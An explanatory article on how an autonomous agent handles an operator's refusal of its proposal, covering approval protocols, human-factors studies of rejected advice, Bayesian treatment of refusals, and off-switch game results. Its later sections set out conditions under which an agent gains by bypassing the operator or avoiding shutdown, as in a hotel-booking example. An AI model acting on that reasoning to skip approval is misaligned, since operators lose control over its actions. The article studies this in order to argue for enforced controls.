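# What an autonomous agent should do when a human operator refuses its proposal

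## How proposals, approval and refusal work

In human-in-the-loop control, an autonomous system (the agent) chooses its next action but cannot take it until a person (the operator) approves. The specific action it submits for approval is a proposal. The agent may be the software behind a fleet of drones, a planner that directs rescue teams, or a language model that edits files and sends messages. This arrangement suits work where a wrong action would have serious consequences and somebody has time to check it first.

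When an operator refuses a proposal, the agent still has its goal and often some idle equipment, so its designers have to decide in advance what it does next. It can offer an alternative, which is a different proposal aimed at the same goal. It can re-issue the proposal, submitting it again later with its substance unchanged. Re-tasking can also follow, in which the agent gets other work or the refused job goes to someone else. The right choice depends mostly on why the operator refused, which the agent can't tell from a bare "no".

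### The approval loop

For example, an agent coordinating drones in a search for flood survivors proposes sending Drone 2 to Sector B. The operator refuses because they have heard by radio that a helicopter is about to enter the sector. The agent has no access to the radio, and its data show no aircraft there.

Suppose searching the sector is worth 10 if the sector is safe and −20 if it is not, and leaving the drone where it is counts as 0. If p is the probability that the sector is safe, the flight has an expected value of 10p − 20(1 − p), or 30p − 20. That is positive only when p is above two thirds. The agent and the operator can agree on both payoffs and still disagree about the flight because they start from different values of p.

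The loop that led to this refusal runs as follows.

1. The agent assesses the situation. From sensor data and messages it forms a situation assessment, which covers the current state of the world and what will happen next: where the drones are, how much charge they have, which sectors nobody has searched, whether the air is clear.
2. It plans, comparing the actions open to it. Drone 2 to Sector B comes out best.
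3. It proposes that action to the operator.
4. It waits, while the operator compares the proposal with a situation assessment of their own.
5. It receives an answer.
6. It acts, or it doesn't. Either way new data come in and the loop starts again.

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use a coarser division into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and carrying out the decision. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. In the drone search, the machine does most of the first three, and a person approves or refuses the decision before the fourth begins.

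As Douer and Meyer point out, a person in the loop does not automatically have a meaningful role, since some operators must decide entirely from automated input that they cannot independently evaluate. An operator who saw only the agent's own map would have approved the flight to Sector B. The refusal is useful because it draws on the radio, which is a separate source of information.

Waiting for approval can also leave a plan out of date. LangChain's *Human in the loop*, the documentation for a toolkit used to build agents on language models, describes a component that checks each intended action against a policy, halts the run if the action needs a human decision, and saves the state so that work can resume later. But conditions outside the software keep changing during the pause. If the operator takes twenty minutes to approve a flight, the approval applies to a plan based on water levels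 and battery readings that are twenty minutes old.

### In the loop and on the loop

Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, tie human-in-the-loop control to exactly this question of pace. The system takes no action without human approval, and events move slowly enough for both parties to know the current state and for the human to evaluate the recommendation. They think it fits discrete decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory. In human-on-the-loop control the agent acts independently while the human receives status updates and gives guidance. That suits work in which human decisions would come too late, or in which not every decision needs approval. (With the human out of the loop, the agent may get some initial guidance but otherwise runs by itself, for example where regular communication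 is impossible.)

People who study drones and cockpits draw much the same distinction between management by consent and management by exception. Under management by consent, automation acts only after a person approves, while under management by exception it acts unless a person objects. Cummings and Mitchell's *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* places these at levels 5 and 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, on which the machine does more at each higher level.

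At one step on the scale, the default is reversed, and the machine acts unless the operator vetoes it. Cummings and Mitchell tested this with 12 participants, who each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. In the most automated condition, the computer armed and fired weapons automatically once the rules of engagement allowed it. The operator could veto the action in a box that appeared up to 30 seconds beforehand. Operators with this support showed signs of automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's output without checking it properly, but the sample was small. Earlier experiments by Ruff and colleagues, which the same paper reviews, partly support this finding. Management by consent had significant advantages over manual control, while the results for management by exception were mixed.

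Under management by exception, the operator in the flood would get a notice that Drone 2 will leave for Sector B in 30 seconds. If the operator spent those 30 seconds listening to the radio call about the helicopter, the drone would take off anyway. Under management by consent, the drone would stay on the ground until the operator approved the flight, so a distracted operator would delay the search.

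### What an operator can answer

"Yes" and "no" are not the only answers, and a system that recognises only those two will misread the others.

| Answer | In the flood search | Where it leaves the proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval | Drone 2 may go to Sector B | Settled; the agent acts |
| Refusal | Drone 2 may not go | Settled; the agent needs another response |
| Edit | Drone 2 may go, but only to the southern half | The changed version has approval, the original does not |
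| Postponement | "Ask me in ten minutes" | Open |
| Silence until a time limit | Nothing arrives | Open, until some rule closes it |

Air traffic control uses different messages for refusal, delay, misunderstanding and system error. *Chapter 14. Data Link Communications*, from the US aviation regulator (the FAA), gives the rules for text messages between oceanic controllers and pilots. A pilot who requests a new altitude may get UNABLE, which is a refusal. STANDBY means that an answer will come shortly, and REQUEST DEFERRED means that the delay will be long. Another message means that the controller did not understand the request and wants the pilot to clarify and resubmit it. ERROR is generated by the system. The controller can also attach a short reason, such as DUE TO TRAFFIC or DUE TO AIRSPACE RESTRICTION, and a similar reason would have given the drone agent most of the information it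 lacked.

The same rules also cover aircraft that cannot always send a standard refusal. Aircraft with FANS 1/A, a type of data-link equipment, cannot reply UNABLE to certain messages that call for a simple acknowledgement. Their crews have to refuse by some other means, and the FAA warns that those means need attention if the exchange is to close properly. When an interface has no option to refuse, people can still refuse, but they may do so through a channel the software doesn't monitor.

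Newer standards for software agents make some of the same distinctions. In the Model Context Protocol, which connects language-model applications to outside tools and data, a user can accept, decline or cancel when a tool's server requests information. Declining is an explicit no, while cancelling means the request ended without a choice, for example because the user pressed Escape or clicked outside the box, or because the browser failed to load. The suggested response is to offer alternatives after a decline and to ask again later after a cancel. The Agent Client Protocol has the same three replies. These are mostly replies to requests for information rather than for permission to act, but the distinction between declining and cancelling applies to proposals with little change.

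The agent learns more from an edit than from a refusal, because an edit shows a version that the operator would accept. LangChain lists editing as a separate decision, alongside approving, rejecting with feedback and responding directly. If the drone operator can only approve or refuse, they have to refuse the whole search even when the southern half is fine, and the agent may abandon a search that it could mostly have carried out.

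An agent that mistakes a refusal for a technical error causes a different problem, because it keeps resubmitting a proposal that a person has already refused. In 2002 the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) published a library of message types for software agents that formally separates the two. A *failure* message means that an agent attempted a feasible action but did not complete it. A *reject-proposal* message means that the sender does not intend the other party to perform the action under the stated conditions, and it includes the reason. Retrying is often sensible after a failure, since a dropped connection may well come back. If the agent also retried after a refusal, Drone 2's flight would reappear on the operator's screen every few seconds while the helicopter crosses the sector, until the operator muted the agent or, worse, approved the flight to get rid of the request.

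Under the FIPA definition, a rejection covers the action under its stated conditions, so a refusal of "Drone 2 to Sector B now" leaves "Drone 2 to Sector B this afternoon" undecided. Operators rarely spell out a refusal's scope, meaning how far it reaches and for how long. The formal model also records only that the sender believed the stated reason at the time, so the agent can't conclude from it that the reason caused the rejection.

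Silence is the hardest case, because the operator may be thinking, be busy, have walked away, or never have received the message. The FAA has a good rule for air traffic controllers facing silence. A controller who is unsure whether an aircraft received a clearance must keep protecting the associated airspace until the crew responds. If the expected response does not come, the controller must try to find out whether the clearance arrived. The controller assumes neither acceptance nor refusal, and keeps the situation safe in either case.

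Commercial software often treats silence as an answer. Rayven's *Approvals + Exceptions*, a product page for a workflow platform, lists three outcomes when an approver misses the time limit: the request goes to a second approver, the system rejects it, or the system approves it. Automatic approval turns management by consent into management by exception, perhaps without anyone having decided to do so. Automatic rejection is safer for Drone 2, and a designer may well want the drone to stay where it is. But if the agent then records a refusal, it would mark Sector B as probably dangerous when the operator may only have been away. The agent can avoid this error by holding the action and recording "no answer".

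### One refusal, four possible reasons

Even after an explicit refusal, the agent has to work out why the operator refused, because the right response depends on the reason. If the operator refused because the helicopter is on its way, Drone 2 should wait and the agent should re-issue the proposal once the sector is clear. If the reason is Drone 2's low battery, Sector B is safe, and the agent should propose an alternative, such as sending Drone 4. If the operator has just learned of people on a roof in Sector D and wants Drone 2 there first, the agent should re-task the drone. If the operator clicked the wrong button, the agent can correct the mistake by asking once for confirmation.

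The agent receives the same "no" in all four cases, but a response that suits one can be harmful in another. Sending Drone 4 instead solves the problem if the operator refused because of the first drone's battery, but if the operator refused because a helicopter is coming, it puts Drone 4 in the same danger.

Changing the plan also affects agents that had no part in the refusal. Bradshaw, Acquisti and colleagues, in *Teamwork-Centered Autonomy for Extended Human-Agent Interaction in Space Applications*, assume that planning with people is always incremental and open to negotiation. They note that when a human changes the overall plan, the agents will have completed different amounts of the old one, so the team may need more negotiation and replanning before the new plan is workable. For example, if the new plan sends Drone 2 to Sector D when Drone 3 is already halfway there, someone has to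 resolve the overlap.

### Markov decision processes

Much of the mathematics of planning under uncertainty uses Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process describes a decision problem by listing the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that an action taken in one state leads to each possible next state, and the reward for taking each action in each state. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, and solving the problem means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with less weight on later rewards. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

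In the flood search, the state would include the drones' positions and charge, the sectors already searched, and whether a helicopter is in Sector B. The 10 and the −20 are rewards. An agent often has to estimate the state from incomplete observations, and the drone agent's estimate is wrong.

*Agile Planning for Real-World Disaster Response*, by Wu, Ramchurn and colleagues, builds refusals into a process of this kind, for a planner that instructs teams of emergency responders. The aim is to avoid computing a whole new plan after every refusal, which is slow and may produce another plan that people reject. In the model, a refusal moves the process to a new state that differs only in its higher count of refusals, and the policy already contains a plan for that state. The paper justifies the assumption that nothing else changes by citing pilot studies in which people resolved rejections in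 a limited time, but the assumption would be risky with a helicopter a few minutes away. The model also treats the state of the world as known, so a refusal carries a penalty but adds no information about that state. But for the drone agent, the refusal is the only sign that anything is wrong in Sector B.

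## Why operators refuse

The flood operator refused because of a radio call that the agent could not hear. Many refusals similarly happen because the operator and the agent see the situation differently. But operators also turn down proposals when they agree with the agent about the facts. In one experiment, air traffic controllers turned down about a quarter of their own earlier solutions when they thought a computer had produced them.

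### Seven causes

Only some of the causes below are mismatches in situation assessment, where the operator and the agent believe different things about the present or the future.

| Cause | In the flood search | Mismatch in situation assessment? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different information about the present | The operator has heard that a helicopter is entering Sector B | Yes |
| Different forecast | The air is calm, but the operator expects strong wind within ten minutes | Yes |
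| Different goals or preferences | The operator minds losing a drone more than the agent's reward figures allow for | No |
| Different way of solving the same problem | The operator would start the search from the other end of the sector | No |
| Distrust of the source | The agent was wrong twice yesterday, so the operator refuses without looking at the map | No |
| Bad timing or overload | The operator is talking to a rescue crew and refuses to clear the screen | No |
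| Error | The operator presses the wrong button, or misreads the map and thinks Sector B is finished | No for the button, yes for the map |

Operators often know things the agent cannot look up. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026), a comparison of coding agents, includes proposals that failed because the agent could not reach private data or a separate code repository. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki of Anthropic's study of why people interrupt its coding agent, 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% were because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, which has little to do with disagreement about the facts.

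An operator's refusal can look like a difference in belief when it comes from a difference in preferences. Suppose the operator and the agent both think there is a 0.75 probability that Sector B is safe. With the earlier payoffs of 10 and −20, the agent expects 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 20 = 2.5 and proposes the flight. An operator who puts the loss at −40 expects −2.5 and refuses. Comparing their data wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because they already agree on the probability.

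Real refusals can be ambiguous. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), which studied clinicians who received AI treatment advice, found that clinicians often toned down plans that were more aggressive than their own practice. One preferred to wait and see how a patient responded to fluids. That could reflect a forecast that the fluids would probably work or a preference for doing less, and the refusal alone doesn't show which.

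Distrust is hard to measure because operators rarely give it as their reason for refusing. In the comparison of coding agents, reviewers cited a lack of confidence in AI-written code in only 0.2% of cases. People express more doubt when asked directly, and only 47% of the clinicians surveyed for *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* agreed that AI systems provide reliable and accurate insights. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reviews earlier research in which experts tended to favour their own judgement even over better recommendations, while novices tended to follow poor ones.

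Experts who refuse because their assessment differs from the agent's can also be wrong. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* compared clinicians' diagnoses before and after they saw an AI recommendation. The recommendation differed from the clinician's initial diagnosis in 499 assessments, and clinicians rejected it in 104 of them. Their final diagnosis was correct in 33 of those 104, compared with 95.9% of the cases in which they accepted the recommendation. Professors of otology rejected about a third of the differing recommendations, twice the rate of senior residents, and were right in 11 of 26 rejections.

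The kind of advice matters too. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed radiologists looking for blood clots in the lungs. Their decisions were more likely to stand after follow-up imaging when they overruled a negative AI result than when they rejected a positive one. So their refusals seem to have been more reliable when they had spotted something the software missed.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

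None of these studies establishes how much of a refusal comes from the content of the advice. MUFASA, a project in Europe's programme to modernise air traffic control, addressed this by giving controllers advice they had unknowingly written themselves.

*Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) defines its central idea, strategic conformance, as the degree to which a decision aid's apparent way of solving problems matches the operator's. Earlier attempts to build software that solved conflicts like an air traffic controller could not guarantee a good match. Replaying the controller's own work comes much closer to guaranteeing one.

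Sixteen controllers at Shannon in Ireland took part. Twelve were working en-route positions, three were at the end of their training and one worked in a tower. In the first week they handled short traffic scenarios without advice. Each contained one planned conflict, meaning two aircraft on course to come too close to each other, and the controllers could solve it by changing an aircraft's heading, speed or both. There were four basic scenarios, each in four versions with the map rotated and the exit points renamed, so a controller met the same conflict several times without recognising it.

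The researchers then spent two weeks turning the recorded solutions into advice. In the fourth week the same controllers returned and worked with what they believed was an automated aid. Half of its advice replayed the controller's own solution to that conflict. The other half came from a colleague who had solved it safely in a different way, by moving a different aircraft or giving a different type or direction of instruction. The controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each piece of advice, and could implement their own solution if they rejected it. They knew that the advice would always solve the conflict, though perhaps not in the best way.

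| Advice | Accepted | Average response | When accepting | When rejecting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controller's own solution | 75.0% | 4.9 s | 4.4 s | 6.0 s |
| Colleague's different solution | 56.6% | 5.9 s | 5.0 s | 7.2 s |

Matching had a statistically significant effect on both acceptance and response time. Controllers also gave matching advice higher agreement ratings. After the sessions, they said they had not recognised any of the advice as their own.

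Even so, they rejected about a quarter of the replays. Westin counts 64 rejections out of 256 (25%), while TU Delft's project page, *Studying factors underlying automation acceptance*, gives 61 (23.8%).

In Westin's study, controllers rejected 175 of 512 pieces of advice, and 111 of the rejected pieces came from colleagues. If controllers had rejected their colleagues' solutions only as often as their own, the total would have been 128, so the difference in strategy accounts for about 47 rejections. That is probably an underestimate, because a controller's preferred solution may have changed in the weeks between the recording and the replay. Westin was also puzzled by the slow rejections, having expected controllers to reject clearly foreign advice faster than their own, and suspected that some of the rejected replays no longer matched the controller's style.

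In this experiment, the operator and the aid could hardly have had different information. Somebody had devised the solution for the same traffic the controller saw on the screen, with no wind or altitude changes, and a display marked the headings that would lead to a conflict. A controller could still misread the screen, but most of the refusals probably weren't caused by a hidden fact like the helicopter.

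The experiment also compared management by consent with management by exception, with a 15-second limit for both. The choice made no detectable difference, perhaps because controllers nearly always answered well before the limit.

### Inconsistency, source and display

In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested three possible explanations for why people reject their own solutions, in a study with fourteen Swedish controllers. The controllers might be inconsistent over time, they might be biased against automation or against advice from any source, or the display might have made the advice hard to understand.

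To test consistency, all fourteen controllers solved the same conflict four times, with the aircraft meeting at a right angle. How consistent they looked depended on how the researchers described a solution. Only three always turned the same single aircraft to the right. But seven always sent the first aircraft they moved behind the other one, and four always sent it in front. The remaining three did each twice. A replay could therefore copy the direction of a turn but miss the part of the solution that the controller cared about, or copy that part but get the direction wrong.

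This makes inconsistency a plausible explanation for the rejected replays in MUFASA, but the follow-up did not show that it was the cause, or that the first experiment had matched its advice on the right features.

Five experienced controllers took part in the test of source bias. Before each run, they were told that the advice came from either another controller or automation. They accepted 19 of the 20 pieces of advice, so acceptance hardly varied, and any distrust of automation had little effect on it. On questionnaires, they rated the supposedly human advice as safer and more like their own work, even though the solutions were identical under both labels. Two controllers reported that they had accepted advice without agreeing with it.

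The other nine participants were trainees, who used two versions of the display. One showed the safe and unsafe headings at the aircraft's current speed, and the other showed them for its whole range of speeds. The trainees found the fuller display easier to understand, but they accepted advice equally often with both. They accepted matching advice 14 times out of 18 (77.8%) and non-matching advice 12 times out of 18 (66.7%). The difference was not statistically significant, as *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* (2016), a separate paper on the trainee study, also reports. It is in the same direction as the MUFASA result, but with nine people and a gap of two acceptances, it is very weak additional evidence.

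### Personalised advice in MAHALO

A later European project, MAHALO, used advice from computer models instead of replays. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, 32 of whom produced usable data. The controllers first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later they received three kinds of advice: personal advice based on their own habits, group advice based on their own and their colleagues' solutions, and optimised advice that ignored their preferences and aimed for safe separation with little deviation from the route.

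The researchers also varied how much the display showed. The lowest level showed only the proposed heading. The middle level added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, and the highest added a written explanation that included the model's target separation distance. Controllers could accept the advice unchanged or edit it, for example by changing the heading by a few degrees. Only the Swedish group could reject it, so the results cover disagreement in general, not just refusal.

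Controllers did not always favour personal advice. In one of the two Swedish scenarios, they agreed more with personal and group advice than with optimised advice. In the other, they agreed more with personal and optimised advice than with group advice. In one Italian scenario, controllers preferred optimised advice to both alternatives, and with the simplest display they even rated it as more like their own solution than the personal advice was.

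The problem is probably that the personal models didn't closely reflect each controller's preferences. The researchers had too little data to train a separate model for each controller, so they based the personal advice on patterns in six repetitions of each conflict. Most controllers had varied between repetitions in which aircraft they moved, which way they turned it or how much separation they achieved. The Italian version of the optimised advice came early and aimed for a tighter separation than most personal models, while the Swedish version came late and aimed for a wider one.

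The separation distance that controllers preferred strongly affected how much they changed the optimised advice. The researchers divided the controllers into halves by how close their usual margin was to the one in the advice. In one Italian scenario with the fullest explanation, the half with similar margins made a median change of zero to the proposed separation, while the other half, who saw the same aircraft in the same places, changed it by a median of 2.57 nautical miles.

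Displaying more explanation had no significant overall effect on acceptance, and the trend was, if anything, negative. A controller might accept a heading shown on its own but reject it if they could also see that its target separation didn't suit them. Explanations can therefore lead operators to refuse more often, for good reasons.

### Mismatches that pilots failed to refuse

An operator may also approve a proposal despite having strong reasons to refuse it.

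*Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) describes a flight simulator study in which thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight descents while responding to instructions (clearances) from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict that should have led the pilot to intervene. A conflict here means a clash between goals or actions, with no second aircraft involved.

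Some of these conflicts came from the goal itself, such as a clearance to descend to an altitude above the aircraft's current one (Olson and Sarter, 1999, *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*). In others, the clearance was acceptable, but the automation did more or less than the pilot expected or carried out the clearance in an undesirable way.

The pilots often missed the conflicts and let the machine proceed, especially under time pressure. They did worst on implementation problems, and worst of all when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter blame a combination of poor feedback from the system and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, adds a plausible explanation. Pilots in automated cockpits tend to check the instruments where they expect a change, so they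 miss extra changes elsewhere. For instance, some flight computers delete all the altitude restrictions for a descent when the pilot selects a different runway. If the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the crew to observe those restrictions, but pilots often don't notice that the computer has deleted them.

Convenience can make problems harder to detect. Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, describes a system that loaded clearances into the aircraft's computers automatically. Pilots who used it knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice the impossible descent. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, some lost time looking for a fault in the autopilot. High trust in air traffic control contributed to poor detection. Low trust in the automation did too, which is surprising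 because distrustful pilots might be expected to check it more carefully.

Operators can also miss a faulty forecast. Olson's review cites a study of a flight-planning aid that sometimes didn't account for where hazardous weather was heading. Pilots often followed its risky suggestions.

Pressure had a similar effect on the MUFASA controllers. They accepted 74.6% of advice in complex traffic and only 57.0% in simple traffic, and Westin suspects that they evaluated it less thoroughly when they were busy. Overload can cause a refusal, as when an operator clears a request from the screen, but in these experiments it was mostly associated with approval, so an agent that looks for mismatches only after a refusal will miss many of them.

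### Do most refusals come from a mismatch?

The strongest support for that claim comes from a study at a university's security operations centre, where analysts investigate alerts about possible intrusions. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) built a language-model agent that gathered evidence about an alert, judged it benign, uncertain or malicious, and drafted a report with a recommendation at the end. Six of the centre's more experienced analysts used it on 108 alerts.

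The analysts kept all or part of the agent's text in 98 cases, but in 34 of those they deleted the action it recommended. When the agent called an alert benign, it recommended no action for them to delete. The 34 refusals therefore came from the other 70 alerts, a rate of nearly half.

Many of the disagreements arose because the agent lacked local knowledge. Of the 40 alerts that the agent called uncertain, analysts closed 26 as benign. Fifteen of those 26 involved a connection through a Cloudflare tunnel, which can make a private computer reachable from outside. Each one looked unusual in isolation, but the analysts knew that students on this network often set up such tunnels. The agent could not have learned this from any of its tools.

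Analysts deleted ten of the agent's recommendations for alerts it had called malicious. In eight of these cases they also recorded a less serious verdict than the agent's, and in the other two the recommended action had already been taken.

But the analysts did not always have extra information. On all seven alerts where they and the agent reached opposite verdicts, the agent chose malicious and the analyst chose benign. One was a clear mistake by the agent, which treated a malware sample in the alert's reference material as if it had been on the university's computer. On five others, the agent and analyst disagreed about how heavily a clean reputation for an internet address should count against a malicious signature. They were weighing the same evidence differently, so giving the agent more data would not have resolved those five.

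The study covers one workplace, and analysts chose which alerts to give the agent. Nobody independently checked who was right. Still, the study traces specific refusals to specific differences in belief, which most studies of rejected advice don't.

Evidence from software development is less clear. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that a maintainer must accept before it takes effect. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) examined 353 rejected pull requests from five coding agents. It attributed 35.7% to clear failures by the agent, such as code that failed its tests, and 31.2% to workflow, such as duplicates or changes replaced by later work. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) looked at 600 rejected pull requests and found that the largest group had received no meaningful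 response from a human reviewer. Counting these as refusals makes agents look more unwelcome than they are.

The number of these rejections that count as mismatches depends on how broadly one defines the word. An agent that submits a duplicate has missed part of the project's current state, and an agent that submits broken code has wrongly treated it as working. If all the failures and workflow cases count, mismatches could account for up to two thirds of Peralta and colleagues' sample. The share is much smaller if a mismatch must involve a fact that the reviewer knew and the agent didn't. The unexplained third of the sample could change either estimate.

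The evidence suggests that refusals often signal that the operator and the agent assess the situation differently, particularly where operators have local knowledge that the agent cannot access. It does not show that most refusals do, because none of these studies sorted its refusals by all seven causes. The MUFASA controllers also rejected about a third of the advice they received, even though the experiment gave them hardly any private information.

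## How strongly a refusal counts as evidence

A refusal may reflect something the operator knows, so an agent shouldn't ignore it, but treating every refusal as proof of danger would often be wrong. Bayes' rule is the standard way to calculate how much a refusal should change the agent's beliefs.

### Bayes' rule and the flight to Sector B

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis after an observation. In the flood search, the observation is a refusal and the hypothesis is that Sector B is unsafe:

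P(unsafe | refusal) = P(refusal | unsafe) × P(unsafe) / P(refusal)

The vertical bar means "given". To use the rule, the agent needs the probability it assigned, before asking, to the proposal being unsafe (the prior). It also needs to know how often this operator refuses unsafe proposals and how often they refuse safe ones.

Suppose the prior chance of danger is 0.3, and the operator refuses 90% of unsafe proposals and 20% of safe ones. The probability that the sector is unsafe and the operator refuses is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The probability that it is safe and the operator refuses is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The total probability of a refusal is therefore 0.41, and the chance of danger after a refusal is 0.27 / 0.41, or about 0.66.

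With the earlier payoffs of 10 for a safe flight and −20 for an unsafe one, the flight had an expected value of +1 before the agent asked and about −9.8 after the refusal. The agent should now agree that the drone ought to stay where it is, even though nobody has told the agent about the helicopter.

The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the ratio between the two refusal rates, 90 / 20 = 4.5. A refusal multiplies the odds of danger by 4.5, so odds of 3 to 7 become 13.5 to 7. If an operator refused safe and unsafe proposals equally often, the ratio would be 1 and the agent would learn nothing about the sector from a refusal.

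A ratio of 4.5 may be too high. The MUFASA controllers rejected about a third of the advice they received, although all of it would have solved the conflict. If the flood operator also refused a third of safe proposals, a refusal would raise the chance of danger to 0.54 instead of 0.66.

Approval is also evidence, and with the original rates it would lower the chance of danger from 0.3 to about 0.05. A second refusal from somebody with separate sources would multiply the odds of danger by 4.5 again, but a repeated refusal from the same operator would add little.

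The refusal rates are hard to estimate. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) treats Bayes' rule as a standard for judging whether a change of belief is warranted, but notes that in ordinary conversation, usually nobody knows the initial confidence or how informative the source is. A log of past proposals only partly solves this for the drone agent. The agent can see how approved flights went, but refused flights never take place, so it often never learns whether the operator was right to refuse them.

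### When the agent still favours the flight

If the prior chance of danger is only 0.03, the same refusal raises it to about 0.12, and the expected value of the flight falls from +9.1 to about +6.3. By its own model, the agent should still think the flight is a good idea.

The flight stops being worth making once the chance of danger passes one third. With a likelihood ratio of 4.5, a refusal raises the chance past that point only if it was above 10% before the refusal. So one refusal from this operator can't change the agent's preferred action if the agent was more than 90% sure that the sector was safe.

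Even if the agent's calculation still favors the flight after a refusal, the agent has no authority to overrule the operator. Under management by consent, it may fly only with the operator's approval. If it could go ahead whenever its own calculation favored flying, the operator could only stop flights that the agent already had doubts about.

The agent's model of the sector may also be wrong. Its prior of 0.03 doesn't account for the radio. Suppose the agent allows a 20% chance that the model is missing something important, and puts the chance of danger at 0.5 if so. Its overall prior becomes 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.124. After a refusal, the chance of danger is about 0.39 and the flight is worth −1.7. A fairly modest doubt about the model therefore reverses the decision. The refusal also raises the chance that the model is missing something important, from 20% to about 38%.

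### The Off-Switch Game

An agent that could act without permission might not ask for it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when such an agent has a reason to ask.

The agent has three options. It can act directly and bypass the operator, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the operator decides whether to allow it or switch the agent off. The agent aims to do what is best for the operator, but it is unsure how good the action would be for them. That value is U, and switching off has a value of 0.

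Without the operator's help, the agent can either act, which has an expected value of E[U], or stop, which has a value of 0. The better option has an expected value of max(E[U], 0).

If it asks, a rational operator who knows U will approve the action when U is positive and refuse when U is negative. The result is U in the first case and 0 in the second, which is the same as max(U, 0). On average, then, asking is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0, so its average must also be at least as large as both averages:

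E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Asking is strictly better if the agent thinks U could be either positive or negative. With a 0.3 chance of danger in Sector B, asking a faultless operator is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, compared with 1 for flying immediately. With a 0.03 chance, asking is worth 9.7 and flying immediately is worth 9.1. The agent should ask even when it is nearly sure the sector is safe, though it gains much less.

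Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a theorem about the value of information, under which free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average. They focus mainly on agents that are unsure what people want. But they also note that the same algebra applies when an agent lacks some key fact and may choose a course the human knows to be disastrous, as with the helicopter.

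Asking helps only if the operator's answer is connected to U. If refusals were random, asking would never beat the better of acting and stopping, and the agent would usually have an incentive to avoid being switched off.

### Operators who make mistakes

The proof assumes that the operator always makes the right choice. As a counterexample, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch.

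They also model a more capable operator who mostly makes mistakes when little is at stake. This operator approves an action with probability π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)), where β measures how error-prone they are. At β close to 0 they are nearly always right, and as β grows their answers approach a coin toss. If the agent's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from asking is:

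Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π′(U) is how quickly the chance of approval rises as the action gets better, and C is the event that the operator overrides the agent's best guess. The first term is large when the agent is uncertain and the operator can tell good actions from bad ones. The second term is the loss the overrides would cause if they were unrelated to U. If the agent is certain about U, the variance is zero, so the agent gains nothing by asking and loses something if the operator might wrongly overrule it.

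The operator in the flood search approves 80% of safe flights and 10% of unsafe ones. If q is the chance that a flight is unsafe, asking the operator is worth 8 − 10q and flying without asking is worth 10 − 30q.

| Chance of danger | Fly without asking | Ask a faultless operator | Ask the flood operator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | +1 | +7 | +5 |
| 0.03 | +9.1 | +9.7 | +7.7 |

The two formulas are equal at q = 0.1, the same threshold as before. When q is lower, a refusal wouldn't change the agent's mind, so following the operator's answer means giving up flights that the agent still expects to go well.

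Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that even a small chance of a misleading answer can make asking worse than acting. An AI assistant is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice, and thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking immediately has an expected value of 40, and asking first has an expected value of 40.5. But if Alice's answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, perhaps because she mishears the question or misreports what she wants, the assistant does better by booking without asking.

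Neth also distinguishes wanting information from deferring. If Alice's answers are misleading 2% of the time, the assistant has no reason to avoid hearing them, but it would book the hotel whatever she said. Whether it defers depends on its prior, and Neth points out that designers may find the right prior as hard to specify as the right goals.

Other papers also find that the incentive is fragile. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that an agent dealing with an imperfectly rational human will leave its off switch alone only if the agent is uncertain. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a veto as safe only to the extent that the agent treats it as information or as a correction of its own errors.

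These are good reasons not to rely on the agent's incentives alone. They matter much less if the software cannot launch the drone without an approval and the agent cannot bypass that control.

### What obedience costs

An agent that always obeys will repeat any mistakes its operator makes. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) measures the resulting harm with a model in which a human gives a robot one order after another. One version of the robot always follows the latest order. The other uses all the orders so far to estimate what the human wants, then takes the action that best fits that estimate.

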